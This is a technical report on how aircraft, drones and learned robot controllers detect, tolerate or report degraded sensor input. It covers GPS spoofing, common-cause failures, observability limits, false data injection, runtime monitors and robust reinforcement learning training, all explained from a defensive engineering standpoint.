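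The longer-term fix was to improve the sensors and the monitoring. The US Department of Transportation published a rule requiring airlines to replace certain sensors, and another US rule required flight computers that better detect blockages, including several at once. The second rule does not specify how the new monitoring works. A stuck-value check could detect several blockages at once, because it works even when the frozen sensors agree.

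### False satellite signals

A radio transmitter can affect many channels from a distance. Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak by the time they reach a receiver. Jamming overwhelms them with noise, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals that produce a wrong position or time.

Duplicate receivers on the same aircraft pick up the same false signals and agree with each other, and a consistent set of false signals also passes the receivers' own parity checks. The false result may then reach several systems that look independent:

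- The navigation computer shows the aircraft in the wrong place and may steer it off its route.
- The aircraft's clock may take its time from the satellites and jump to a false time or date.
- The terrain warning system looks up the false position on its map of the ground. It may sound an alarm over flat land or stay silent near a mountain.
- The inertial system, which calculates position from gyros and accelerometers, may use satellite positions to correct its drift, and the corrections then pull it towards the false position.

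The clock can cause trouble after the interference has ended. In August 2024, Ken Munro of the security company Pen Test Partners told Reuters about a case he had heard of second-hand, in which an airliner's clocks jumped forward by years. The aircraft reportedly lost its encrypted communications, and engineers took weeks to restore it.

Inertial navigation can reveal spoofing only if the aircraft also keeps an inertial position estimate that satellite data have not corrected. The comparison must still allow for the inertial system's normal drift. If the allowance is 2 nautical miles per hour, a false position that moves away from the true one at just under 2 knots stays within the limit. After ten minutes, the aircraft is about 600 m from the position its instruments show. Ground radio beacons provide another comparison where they still exist.

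The Swedish Transport Agency had registered 733 incidents of interference in 2025 by 28 August, compared with 55 in all of 2023. In June 2025, EASA and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, said that losses of GPS signal in IATA's flight data had increased by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Pilots have probably become more willing to report interference, which would inflate the Swedish increase, and a count of lost signals is a poor measure of spoofing, in which the receiver still has a signal. Even with better data, the beta-factor model would fit this kind of failure poorly, because a fixed β describes an average over many flights, while on a route past an active jammer every receiver is likely to fail.

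### Making channels fail differently

Using sensors that work on different physical principles is the best protection against failures with a shared physical cause. Ice that blocks an airspeed probe does not affect a gyro, and a GPS jammer does not affect a barometer. A car with only cameras lacks this protection, because fog can degrade all of them at once.

Comparing different types of sensor is less precise, though. Two barometers in the same air should agree within a metre or so, but a barometer and a satellite receiver can differ by much more when both are healthy, so the alarm threshold has to be higher. Software can also make physically independent sensors depend on each other. PX4 uses satellite height to correct its barometer, so a false satellite height that changes slowly could make a correct barometer look biased.

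Buying sensors from different suppliers protects against a manufacturing defect or a design error in one product. All three sensors on the Lufthansa aircraft had the same part number. A second supplier's vane might have kept moving, but it would still have been a small vane in the same freezing air. Other suppliers' products have faults too. Three years before the incident, EASA had ordered airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors made by Thales, a different manufacturer.

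Separating the channels protects against local damage. A bird strike on one side of the nose leaves the sensor on the other side intact, and separate power supplies keep one electrical fault from shutting down every channel. Separation did not help on flight 888T, where sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage froze after workers had rinsed both sides. Channels also have to exchange data before they can be compared, and a fault may spread through any of these connections.

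### Does different software fail independently?

Three computers running the same program share its mistakes. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system takes a vote on the programs' outputs. If the teams' mistakes were independent, the arithmetic for independent sensor failures would also apply to software.

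John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

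Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 130 inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation a year earlier. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never speak to each other still tend to go wrong on the hard ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Independence predicts that two versions fail together once in a million inputs, but the true figure is

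0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 100 in a million. In general, if θ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input,

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, versions developed independently fail together more often than they would if their failures were statistically independent.

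Critics of the experiment objected that students are not professional engineers and that 200 tests were too few to weed out poor versions. Knight and Leveson replied that they had claimed only that the assumption of independence failed in their experiment, and that anyone who relied on it elsewhere needed evidence for it. Without such evidence, multiplying two programs' failure rates cannot show that a system is safe.

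Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that if three of the 27 versions are picked at random, at least two of them fail together on about 37 inputs in a million. The average single version's failure rate is 19 times higher. If the versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about one input in a million.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two programs written using deliberately different methods could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This could happen if the inputs that one team's method makes hard are easy with the other's. It is difficult to demonstrate for a particular pair of programs, because coincident failures in good software are too rare to measure by testing. An analysis by Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor changes, such as using different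 programming languages, would not reduce them much.

Aircraft makers disagree about whether the extra cost is worthwhile. Airbus had separate teams write the software for the A330, while Boeing used one program for the 777 and translated it with different compilers for three types of processor. Boeing's method protects against a faulty compiler or processor but leaves any mistake in the program in every lane. Airbus's method can catch a coding mistake by one team, but neither method catches a mistake in the specification. On Qantas flight 72, the flaw was in the rule for handling spikes, so a second team that implemented the rule correctly would have reproduced the flaw.

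## Which degraded inputs can no monitor detect?

No monitor can distinguish a fault from healthy operation if the fault produces exactly the same data as a healthy vehicle in a different state. A monitor computes its output from the data, so it must respond to both cases in the same way. It either misses the fault or raises a false alarm on the healthy vehicle. Other missed faults can be found with a better test. For example, the innovation test missed the slow barometer drift, but a rangefinder would have exposed it.

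Whether such faults exist depends on the sensors and on how the vehicle moves. Engineers can often work this out before they build anything.

### One sensor with a constant bias

Suppose a robot on a straight rail moves exactly as far as its commands specify. Its only sensor reads the position x plus an unknown constant bias b. Two different histories then produce the same readings:

| Moment | Healthy sensor | Sensor with a 5 m bias | Reading in both cases |
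|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Robot at 30 m | Robot at 25 m | 30 m |
| After a command of +2 m | Robot at 32 m | Robot at 27 m | 32 m |
| After a command of −4 m | Robot at 28 m | Robot at 23 m | 28 m |

The general way to check for this is the observability matrix, which lists how each reading depends on the unknown quantities. Once the computer has subtracted the known movements, every reading equals the starting position plus b:

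| Reading | Coefficient of the starting position | Coefficient of b |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. This matrix has rank 1 because its second row repeats the first, and solving for two unknowns requires rank 2. The readings therefore determine the sum of position and bias but not how much of that sum is bias. Later readings repeat the same row, so the rank stays at 1.

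Outside information can supply the missing row. If the robot always starts from a dock at a known position, the first reading reveals the bias. A bias that appears later causes a jump in the readings that doesn't match any command, although on a real vehicle small unplanned movements could hide a slow drift.

The way the system changes can also reveal a bias. Suppose a sensor measures how much warmer an object is than its surroundings, and this difference shrinks by a known 10% between readings. The two rows are then (1, 1) and (0.9, 1), and the rank is 2. If the readings are 12° and 11°, the 1° drop must be 10% of the true difference, so the object was 10° warmer at the first reading and the bias is 2°.

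If the difference shrank by only 0.1% between readings, the rank would still be 2, so the bias would be observable in theory. But it would be almost impossible to measure, because an error of 0.01° in the measured fall would change the calculated temperature difference by 10°.

Whether a command can expose a fault also depends on the fault's form. If the robot's sensor has no bias but reads 10% too high, a command to move 2 m changes the reading by 2.2 m, which exposes the error. No command can expose a constant bias, because every command changes both histories by the same amount.

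### Adding more sensors

A second position sensor makes the bias observable if that sensor is known to have no bias of its own. The rows become (1, 1) and (1, 0), the rank is 2, and the difference between the readings is the bias.

If either sensor could be wrong, there are three unknowns (the position and two biases) and only two readings, so the system can detect a fault but can't identify which sensor is faulty.

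A third sensor adds a reading but also another possible bias, so the rank is still one too low. The voter's assumption that at most one sensor is wrong resolves the ambiguity, but that assumption failed on Lufthansa flight 1829, when two vanes froze.

### How many wrong sensors can a system tolerate?

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) extends this reasoning to systems with any number of sensors and quantities. It assumes that the sensors have no noise, the model is exact, and up to q sensors can send any values. The system can always recover its state if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

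In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) express the condition as 2q-sparse observability, which means that the state must remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves a similar result for a class of nonlinear systems.

A small case shows why the number doubles. Suppose two possible states, P and Q, would produce different readings on only two sensors. One of these sensors sends the reading that fits P, and the other sends the reading that fits Q. The other sensors' readings fit both states. If P is true, only the second sensor is wrong, and if Q is true, only the first is. A system that must allow for one wrong sensor can't tell which state is true.

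For q = 1, the remaining sensors must still measure the quantity after any two are removed, so three identical sensors satisfy the condition and two don't.

Detection alone is easier. A fault in q sensors can stay hidden only if the readings also fit a healthy system in another state, and the two states then differ on no more than those q sensors. The system therefore has to remain observable after the removal of any q sensors, not 2q. For identical sensors without noise, the two conditions give:

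| Identical sensors | Wrong sensors that comparison can always detect | Wrong sensors that the system can always outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

No arrangement of sensors can guarantee recovery once half of them are wrong. This limit describes the worst case, in which the wrong sensors agree with each other. If two of four airspeed sensors fail and read 290 and 330 knots while the other two agree on 250, the system may well pick the right pair, but this is not guaranteed.

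A system with more sensors can tolerate fewer faults. Suppose a drone knows its acceleration and needs its height and climb rate. Three altimeters can tolerate one fault, because any one of them gives the height directly and the climb rate from successive readings. Two altimeters and three climb-rate sensors can't tolerate a fault, because height is unobservable without an altimeter, so if the two altimeters disagree, nothing shows which one is right.

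The satellite's six gyros are a similar case. At any one moment, any four of them determine the three components of the rotation, so the system can isolate one wrong gyro. It can't always isolate two, because any two gyros would then have to be enough to determine the rotation. After the computer has dropped gyro 2, removing gyros 4 and 5 leaves 1, 3 and 6, whose axes all lie in one plane. None of these three measures rotation about the line perpendicular to that plane, which is why an error in gyro 4 looked the same as an error in gyro 5.

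Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all combinations of dynamics and sensors reach the theoretical limit, which is the largest whole number of corrupted sensors below half the total. "Almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries. Real instruments often respond to only one or two quantities, so exceptions are common enough to check for.

If the state contains n quantities, the number of faults that the system can correct stops increasing after n readings. For height and climb rate, that is two readings. Further readings help to average out noise, but they can't resolve an ambiguity that remains after the first two.

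Even when the state is recoverable in principle, finding it may take too much computation. The most capable method searches for the smallest set of faulty sensors that could explain the data, and the work can grow very quickly with the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also analysed a faster method, which picks the state that minimises the total disagreement with the data, but it can need stricter conditions to correct the same number of faults.

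Mid-value selection is the faster method for combining readings from three identical sensors at one moment. If the readings are 249, 250 and 264 knots, it selects 250. The differences between 250 and the three readings add up to 15 knots, and any other value would give a larger total.

### False data that fit the model

A residual test has a blind spot of its own. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, considered a system that estimates its state x from readings y using the relation y = Hx plus noise, the same form as in the parity equations. Let x̂ be the estimate, and let c be any change in the state. If someone adds Hc to the readings, the estimate shifts by c, and the residual becomes

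(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂

This equals the original residual, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever the size of c. Parity equations also miss the false readings, because VH = 0 implies VHc = 0.

Liu and colleagues' theorem is about an attacker who knows H and can alter the necessary meters. They describe these as strong requirements because a power grid's configuration is generally hard to obtain. But a false input of this form can arise without an attacker. For three barometers, H is a column of three ones. When a change in the weather makes all three read 5 m too high, it adds Hc to the readings, with c = 5 m.

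A model of the vehicle's motion can help detect false data, because the data must then be consistent over time as well as at one moment. The model can expose a sudden shift, but not a constant bias present from the start, as the rail robot shows. To detect that bias, the system needs a sensor that the same cause can't alter, such as a rangefinder.

### What does a monitor of a learned controller need to know?

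A runtime monitor can guard a learned controller by handing control to a simpler fallback controller before the system becomes unsafe. The monitor also reads sensors, so the limits on state estimation seem to apply to it in full. In the single-author preprint *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, however, Al-Eryani (2026) argues that the monitor only has to know whether the system is inside its safe range.

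Suppose a drone has one sensor for horizontal position and three altimeters. If the position sensor is wrong, no other sensor can replace it, so the drone can't guarantee a correct estimate of its full state when even one sensor may be wrong. A monitor that only enforces a minimum height over flat ground can ignore the position sensor and tolerate one wrong altimeter.

Al-Eryani's theorem generalizes this to monitors that interrupt the learned controller only after the safety-relevant quantity has left a set range. Such a monitor can guarantee safety with any q corrupted channels exactly when removing any 2q channels leaves only ambiguities that do not affect that quantity. The proof assumes that the controller can drive the system into the ambiguous states.

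The reference system was a simulated mobile phone network, not a vehicle. It had six cells in a ring, and load that one cell shed moved to its neighbours. Six measurement channels came from phones and two from counters inside the base stations. The number of corrupted channels that the monitor could tolerate depended on what the safety limit covered:

| Safety limit applies to | Corrupted channels tolerated |
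|---|---|
| The load in every cell | 1 |
| The load in one cell | 2 |
| The load in two cells on opposite sides | 2 |
| The load in three cells | 1 |
| The total load | 3 |

False data can hide a shift of load from one cell to another, but the shift doesn't change the total load. The row for three cells shows that a narrower limit doesn't always help. In a wider test on 32 simulated networks, a limit on total load raised the tolerance in 78% of cases, but never in networks arranged as a chain.

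Trusted sensors made a larger difference. With a third trusted counter, the system could determine every cell's load from the counters alone. It could then tolerate errors in all six phone channels at once, compared with only one channel when it had two counters. The trusted second sensor on the rail helped in the same way on a smaller scale. This result depends on the counters being trustworthy.

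The condition is proven necessary and sufficient only when the measurements have no noise. With noise, it is still necessary but not enough to guarantee safety. Al-Eryani proposes a cautious monitor for this case, which hands over control if any state that fits the data would be unsafe. If the noise stays within a known bound, the true state is always among the states the monitor checks, so it always hands over control when the true state is unsafe.

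A monitor that hands control to a fallback controller whenever an unsafe state fits the sensor data will raise false alarms. If the sensors leave too much ambiguity, some unsafe state will always fit, and the fallback controller will stay in charge permanently. An attacker can also force a handover. The redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX involves a similar tradeoff, since it shuts off when its two angle-of-attack vanes disagree.

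Al-Eryani also found that calculating the tolerance from a fitted model can overstate it. For a model fitted to 400 samples with an error of about 0.14%, calculating from its exact rank gave a tolerance of three corrupted channels, when the network could tolerate only one.

Suppose a slightly wrong model of the rail robot assumes that its position shrinks by 0.1% between readings. The observability matrix then has rank 2, so the bias appears to be observable. If the robot stands still and its sensor reads 30 m every time, only a position of zero and a bias of 30 m fit the model. Designers therefore need to compare the matrix's distance from losing rank with the noise.

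All these figures come from simulation, and Al-Eryani makes claims about the mechanisms, not the particular numbers. The general point that a monitor can ignore errors irrelevant to its safety limit follows from a simple argument and doesn't depend on the phone network. Finding how much tolerance this adds on an aircraft or a car would take a separate calculation.

### Acting in order to learn

Two explanations that fit the data so far may predict different responses to the next command, so a system can choose that command partly to tell them apart. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passive fault detection, which only analyses the data, from active detection, which adds a small extra input to the normal control. Active detection can help when a feedback controller masks a fault by compensating for it.

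For example, a car drives along a straight road, and its two speed sensors read 20 and 25 m/s. At low speeds, when the tyres barely slip,

turn rate = speed × tan(steering angle) / wheelbase

A car's turn rate is approximately its speed times its steering angle, divided by its wheelbase. On a straight course, the expected turn rate is zero at any speed, so the gyro can't help distinguish 20 m/s from 25 m/s. If a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase steers by 0.2°, its turn rate should be about 1.5 degrees per second at 20 m/s and 1.9 at 25 m/s, a difference that an accurate gyro can detect. However, this steering also moves the car sideways by 26 to 40 cm within a second.

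Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, developed a method of this kind for finding corrupted sensors. Their software keeps an estimated probability that each sensor is corrupted and updates it when an anomaly detector raises an alert. To test a suspect sensor, it proceeds as follows:

1. It computes one state estimate with the sensor and another without it.
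2. It predicts the next measurements from each estimate.
3. It chooses the command that makes the two predictions differ most, among those that should keep the system safe under both estimates.
4. It compares the next measurements with the predictions and updates the probability.

Probing can separate the two predictions only if the command's effect depends on the state. Steering works because the same steering angle turns a faster car more quickly. A command of 2 m moves the rail robot by 2 m wherever it is, so probing can't reveal the robot's constant bias, as the rank calculation implies.

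Andersson and Dán tested the method on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole. The cart had a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial sensor, and the attacks added constant errors to one or more of them. In 50 runs of each scenario, the cart dropped the pole less often with this method than with five alternatives, which all failed every time in the longer attacks.

Most of that comparison doesn't isolate the value of probing, because the method also identifies and disables sensors passively. A version without probing also beat the alternatives, but the version with probing did better, especially when the attack affected several sensors. In one scenario, the version with probing detected sooner that the encoder was trustworthy again while the inertial sensor was still under attack.

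A probe can push the system away from its target, so the software used one only when it was unsure about a sensor, at probabilities between 0.50 and 0.59. Andersson and Dán set this range by optimising against simulated attacks. When they optimised on healthy data instead, the range shrank to almost nothing and the software never probed, because probing can disturb the system and healthy data contains no faults to detect.

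Zaccaria and colleagues handle this trade-off by limiting how often the system's output may stray too far from its target. Within that limit, they use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error in simulation, to find commands that make a separate fault detector more accurate. They applied the method to faulty actuators in a three-tank system, so their work supports the general approach but not its use on sensors.

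A vehicle can sometimes get the same information from a manoeuvre it has to make anyway, as in the 737's take-off check for a jammed vane. But no manoeuvre helps if all the sensors that would register the difference have errors that are consistent with one another. If the car's gyro also wrongly reports a turn rate that matches the wrong speed, the steering test will confirm that speed.

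## Can a learned controller recognise that its own input is degraded?

In the steering test, engineers wrote the rule that tells a good speed sensor from a bad one. A learned controller, or policy, might acquire such rules in training, because a simulator can expose it to thousands of faults. Coping with a bad input can mean three different things, though:

- **Tolerating:** the policy's actions stay good enough although the input is wrong.
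- **Adapting:** the policy changes its behaviour after the fault appears.
- **Reporting:** the policy outputs a signal about the fault that people or other software can read.

A learned controller can tolerate a sensor fault, adapt to it or report it, and it can do one of these without the others. A drone that always keeps 10 m above the treetops tolerates a barometer error of 5 m. It adapts if it starts to follow its rangefinder instead of the barometer, and it reports the fault if it sends the message "barometer suspect". The distinction matters for safety because a fallback controller can take over only if something reports the fault.

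### The single-estimate argument

Suppose a policy has no memory and receives only the current state estimate. The hovering drone's estimate is 30 m. Either the drone really is at 30 m, or it is at 25 m and its barometer reads 5 m high. If ŝ is the estimate and π(ŝ) is the action that the policy chooses, then

ŝ (healthy) = ŝ (faulty), so π(ŝ healthy) = π(ŝ faulty)

A larger network or more training can't change this, because a function gives one output for each input. A policy that chooses its actions partly at random still has the same probability of choosing each action in both cases. Adding an alarm output doesn't help, since the alarm would sound in both cases or in neither.

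The policy can still learn to tolerate the error. Suppose the barometer reads 5 m high in one training flight out of ten, and training minimises the average squared height error. Because the policy can't tell faulty flights from healthy ones, the best it can do is fly half a metre higher on every flight. Healthy drones then hover 0.5 m too high, and faulty ones hover 4.5 m too low instead of 5 m.

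A learned controller can use two kinds of information to distinguish a degraded input from a correct one. The first is a history of inputs and actions. A jump from 30 m to 35 m in a tenth of a second shows up in the history but not in any single estimate. The history should include the controller's own actions because a change that is normal after one command can be impossible after another. The second is another source of information, such as a rangefinder whose reading of 25 m disagrees with the estimate.

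Neither always works. A history can't reveal the rail robot's constant bias, because a healthy robot could have produced the same history. The memory may also be too short. Once the drone has settled at the wrong height, a policy that remembers one second has only a steady 30 m in its memory. A policy that receives only the Kalman filter's output never gets the innovations, which briefly contained the evidence. Designers can fix the problem of the missing innovations by giving the policy either those or the raw readings as well.

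### False estimates unlike anything in training

The argument assumes that the false estimate matches a state the vehicle could be in, but many false estimates don't. A height of −50 m is impossible for a drone over flat land. Values that are each plausible can also be impossible together, such as an angle of attack that doesn't fit the pitch and climb angles. A policy without memory could learn to flag such an estimate, because the other values give it a second source to check against.

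An ordinary policy is not trained to recognise degraded input. It must output an action for every input, and training scores only those actions. If an input lies far from the training data, the network extrapolates, and the action may be sensible or dangerous. To get a warning, the designer has to add and train a separate output for it, or attach a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

An unfamiliar input can still be correct. When Hakuto-R flew over a cliff, its software rejected a correct altitude reading that it had not predicted, and an alarm based on novelty could have made the same mistake. Training a controller on simulated faults may help it tolerate them, but it also makes them familiar, so novelty becomes a weaker sign of a fault unless the training labels the faults.

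*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next, to decide which sensors an agent should ignore. The agent measures surprise, which is how unexpected its inputs are given the model's predictions. In simulated tasks, including one with a stop sign and up to five failed sensors, the agent could identify failed sensors and shut them off without being told that any had failed. Surprise resembles a learned version of the innovation, so it may also miss slow drifts.

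### Training against small errors

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for tolerating observation errors of limited size. Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the system is in a state s, the policy chooses an action, and the system moves to a new state and returns a reward. The paper adds an adversary that replaces s with a false state from a permitted set, B(s). The policy acts on the false state, but the system still moves from the true one. The paper gives the example of a car that hits a wall because it plans its route from a wrong GPS position.

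In their experiments with simulated robots, the opponent could change every number in the input by up to a fixed amount, for example 0.075 after rescaling. One version of the training works as follows:

1. The policy runs in the simulator, and the computer records the states it passes through.
2. For each state s, the computer searches B(s) for the false state ŝ that would change the action most.
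3. It adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the square of this change.
4. It updates the network to earn a high reward while keeping the penalty low.

For a policy with one action, whose average is μ and whose random scatter has variance σ², the penalty is

½ × sum over s of the largest value of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ²

A theorem supports this choice. It says that the worst opponent can reduce the expected total reward by at most α times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities for s and ŝ. This difference runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities that don't overlap. The constant is

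α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest reward in one step

where γ sets how much future rewards count. At a typical γ of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward in one step. The total expected reward can't exceed 100 times that reward, so the theorem tells designers something useful only if the probabilities differ by less than about 1%. It explains why the penalty should help but doesn't show that a particular robot is safe.

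The measured improvement was large. These are average rewards for three simulated walking robots, with and without the strongest of five attacks:

| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attack | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

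Simply attacking the policy during half of its training steps worked badly. The Hopper trained that way earned only 174 even without an attack.

The penalty discourages the policy from learning to recognise degraded input, because it rewards acting the same way on true and false inputs. Suppose the hovering drone's policy commands a climb rate of k × (30 − estimate). If the estimate can be wrong by 0.5 m, the error changes the command by 0.5 m/s when k is 1 but by only 0.2 m/s when k is 0.4, so the penalty favours the smaller k. But if the barometer consistently reads 5 m too high, the drone ends up 5 m too low with either value, although it sinks more slowly with the smaller k.

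The theory also assumes that the error depends only on the current state and follows the same rule throughout, so it doesn't cover drift that grows with time. Later, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) strengthened the opponent by training it along with the policy, and *Admissable* (2026) trained policies against an opponent that removes inputs.

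### Hiding sensors during training

Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies*, trained policies to handle the complete loss of a sensor. During training, the software repeatedly picks a random group of sensors that excludes at least one, then drops each sensor in the group with a set probability, so the policy has to learn to move using whichever sensors remain. For simple sensors such as joint encoders, the policy also receives a flag for each one, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing.

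Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with seven sensors, was tested with one sensor removed at a time. With all sensors working, an ordinary policy scored 900 to 950 points. When the software replaced the missing readings with zeros, that policy coped well if the sensor hardly mattered, but its worst scores were between a fifth and a twentieth of its best. Using another network to guess the missing values from the previous ten states narrowed this range. A policy trained with missing sensors did better than either method and kept a high average reward.

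For the two-legged robot Cassie, no policy worked in simulation when sensor readings were replaced with zeros. With the new training, the physical robot kept walking after losing its left shin sensor. The tests did not include losing any sensor that the robot's low-level controller needed.

Peri and colleagues assume that something else has already detected the failure. The flag is the second source of information that the single-estimate argument requires, but nothing sets it to 0 when the degradation is silent. If a shin sensor were stuck at a plausible angle, its flag would stay at 1. The surprise method addresses this gap by attempting to identify which sensors to drop.

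*Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) describes training that hides random parts of a four-legged robot's sensor data so that its policy can work with different combinations of sensors. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) tested navigation by camera and by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Training with noise generally helped in noisy areas, but the researchers still judged the resulting behaviour unacceptable where safety is critical.

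### A legged robot that learned to discount its map

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest early example of a policy that adapts to believable but wrong input. It describes a controller trained for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that builds a height map of the ground from lidar or depth cameras. The map is often wrong because tall grass looks like solid ground and a shiny floor can look like a trench. The robot also measures its joints and body motion, and these measurements show what its feet have actually touched.

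In the first stage of training, a teacher policy learned to walk in simulation with exact knowledge of the terrain, the friction and the forces on the robot. In the second, a student policy learned to copy the teacher's actions using only what the real robot can measure, with errors added to the map. In 60% of the training runs, the map had ordinary noise. In 30% it had large offsets, like those from soft ground or a drifting position estimate, and in 10% the noise was so large that the map was useless.

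The student was also trained to reconstruct the true terrain from its inputs and memory, which encouraged it to compare the map with what it sensed through its feet. To combine the two, the network calculates a number between 0 (ignore) and 1 (use in full) for each feature of the map and multiplies the feature by it. This number is similar in function to the Kalman gain, but the network learns from examples how to calculate it.

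Miki and colleagues then tried to mislead the robot:

- In front of a foam block, the robot prepared to step onto solid ground. When its foot sank in, the policy lowered its internal estimate of the surface and kept the lower value after lifting the foot.
- A block made of clear plastic did not appear on the map. The robot walked as if on flat ground, touched the block, raised its estimate and changed its gait.
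- With its sensors covered, the robot received random noise in place of a map. It bumped into the first stair, adjusted and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

The foam test fits the single-estimate argument well. Foam and concrete look the same on the map, and the policy treated them the same until foot contact provided a second source of information. The recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next, then retained the information from that contact.

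Ignoring the map all the time would have been a simpler way to tolerate its errors, but the robot would have walked more slowly and climbed less well. An earlier controller without a map walked at 0.6 m/s and began to fail on steps 20 cm high. The new one walked at 1.2 m/s and reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. It also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without a fall.

This kind of correction comes only after contact, which is too late at the edge of a cliff. If the map has a gap there, the policy acts as if the ground continues, and the robot may step off. Miki and colleagues suggest that a policy with an explicit measure of its own uncertainty could have the robot probe the ground with a foot before stepping. They could also decode the network's internal estimate of the terrain, but they used this for training and inspection, not to raise an alarm, so the robot adapted to a bad map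 without reporting it.

*Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) applied the same kind of network to a two-legged robot.

### A critic that knows about the fault

Training with an asymmetric, or privileged, critic passes on knowledge of the fault less directly than Miki's teacher, which showed the student what to do. Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts the reward the actor will earn. If the actor does better than predicted, training makes its actions more likely. Only the actor runs on the finished robot, so in simulation the critic can receive information that the robot will never have.

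Suppose a good controller scores 100 points with healthy thrusters and 40 with four broken ones, and both cases are equally common. A critic without fault information predicts the average, 70, in both cases. If the actor finds a way to score 60 with broken thrusters, the result is 10 points below this critic's prediction, so training discourages the behaviour. A critic with fault information predicts 40, so the same result is 20 points better than predicted and training encourages it.

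Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested this in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (August 2026), using a simulated floating platform with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel. The platform had to reach a target from up to 3 m away and stay within 5 cm of it for 50 steps. Up to four thrusters could be weak, dead or stuck open. The actor received the platform's position relative to the target, its orientation and its motion, but no fault information.

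| Controller | What received the true fault | Success with four faults |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Actor, also in use | 82.4% |
| Memory | Critic, in training only | 70.2% |
| No memory | Critic, in training only | 66.4% |
| Last 32 inputs, no readable fault estimate | Critic, in training only | 64.4% |
| Last 32 inputs, readable fault estimate | Critic and fault estimator, in training only | About 59% |
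| Memory, best of four designs | Nothing | 4.0% |
| Baseline without memory | Nothing | 4.8% |

The informed critic accounts for most of the difference between success and failure. In the cleanest comparison, actors with the same small memory reached 70.2% with the informed critic and 4.0% without it. The baseline is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in one place as trained without failures and elsewhere implies that it was trained with them. Results for the memory-only designs also varied widely between training runs, so those designs may have failed because training got stuck, and different training might make better use of memory.

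An actor without memory or fault information can still succeed two times in three because its position and velocity readings are correct. When a dead thruster lets the platform drift, the next reading shows the drift and the actor responds. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also disabled four thrusters in the middle of a run. The success rate fell by 5.5 points for the actor with memory and by 5.4 points for the one without. They conclude that training had built the fault tolerance into the network's weights and that the network was not diagnosing faults during the run, which in this report's terms makes most of the ability tolerance.

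The policy also coped with faults it may have had no way to identify. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez think a thruster stuck open is probably unobservable from passive motion alone, because it pushes by the same amount whatever the command. With four thrusters stuck open, the controller with memory succeeded 72.7% of the time, compared with 52.2% when four were dead. Dead thrusters were harder to handle because they left less thrust available.

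The controller required to give a readable estimate of the faults scored 11 points lower than the best controller. The reporting requirement doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two controllers also store the past differently. The closest comparison is with a design that uses the same 32 inputs but isn't trained to make its estimate readable. That design reached 64.4%, so the requirement itself lowered the score by about five points.

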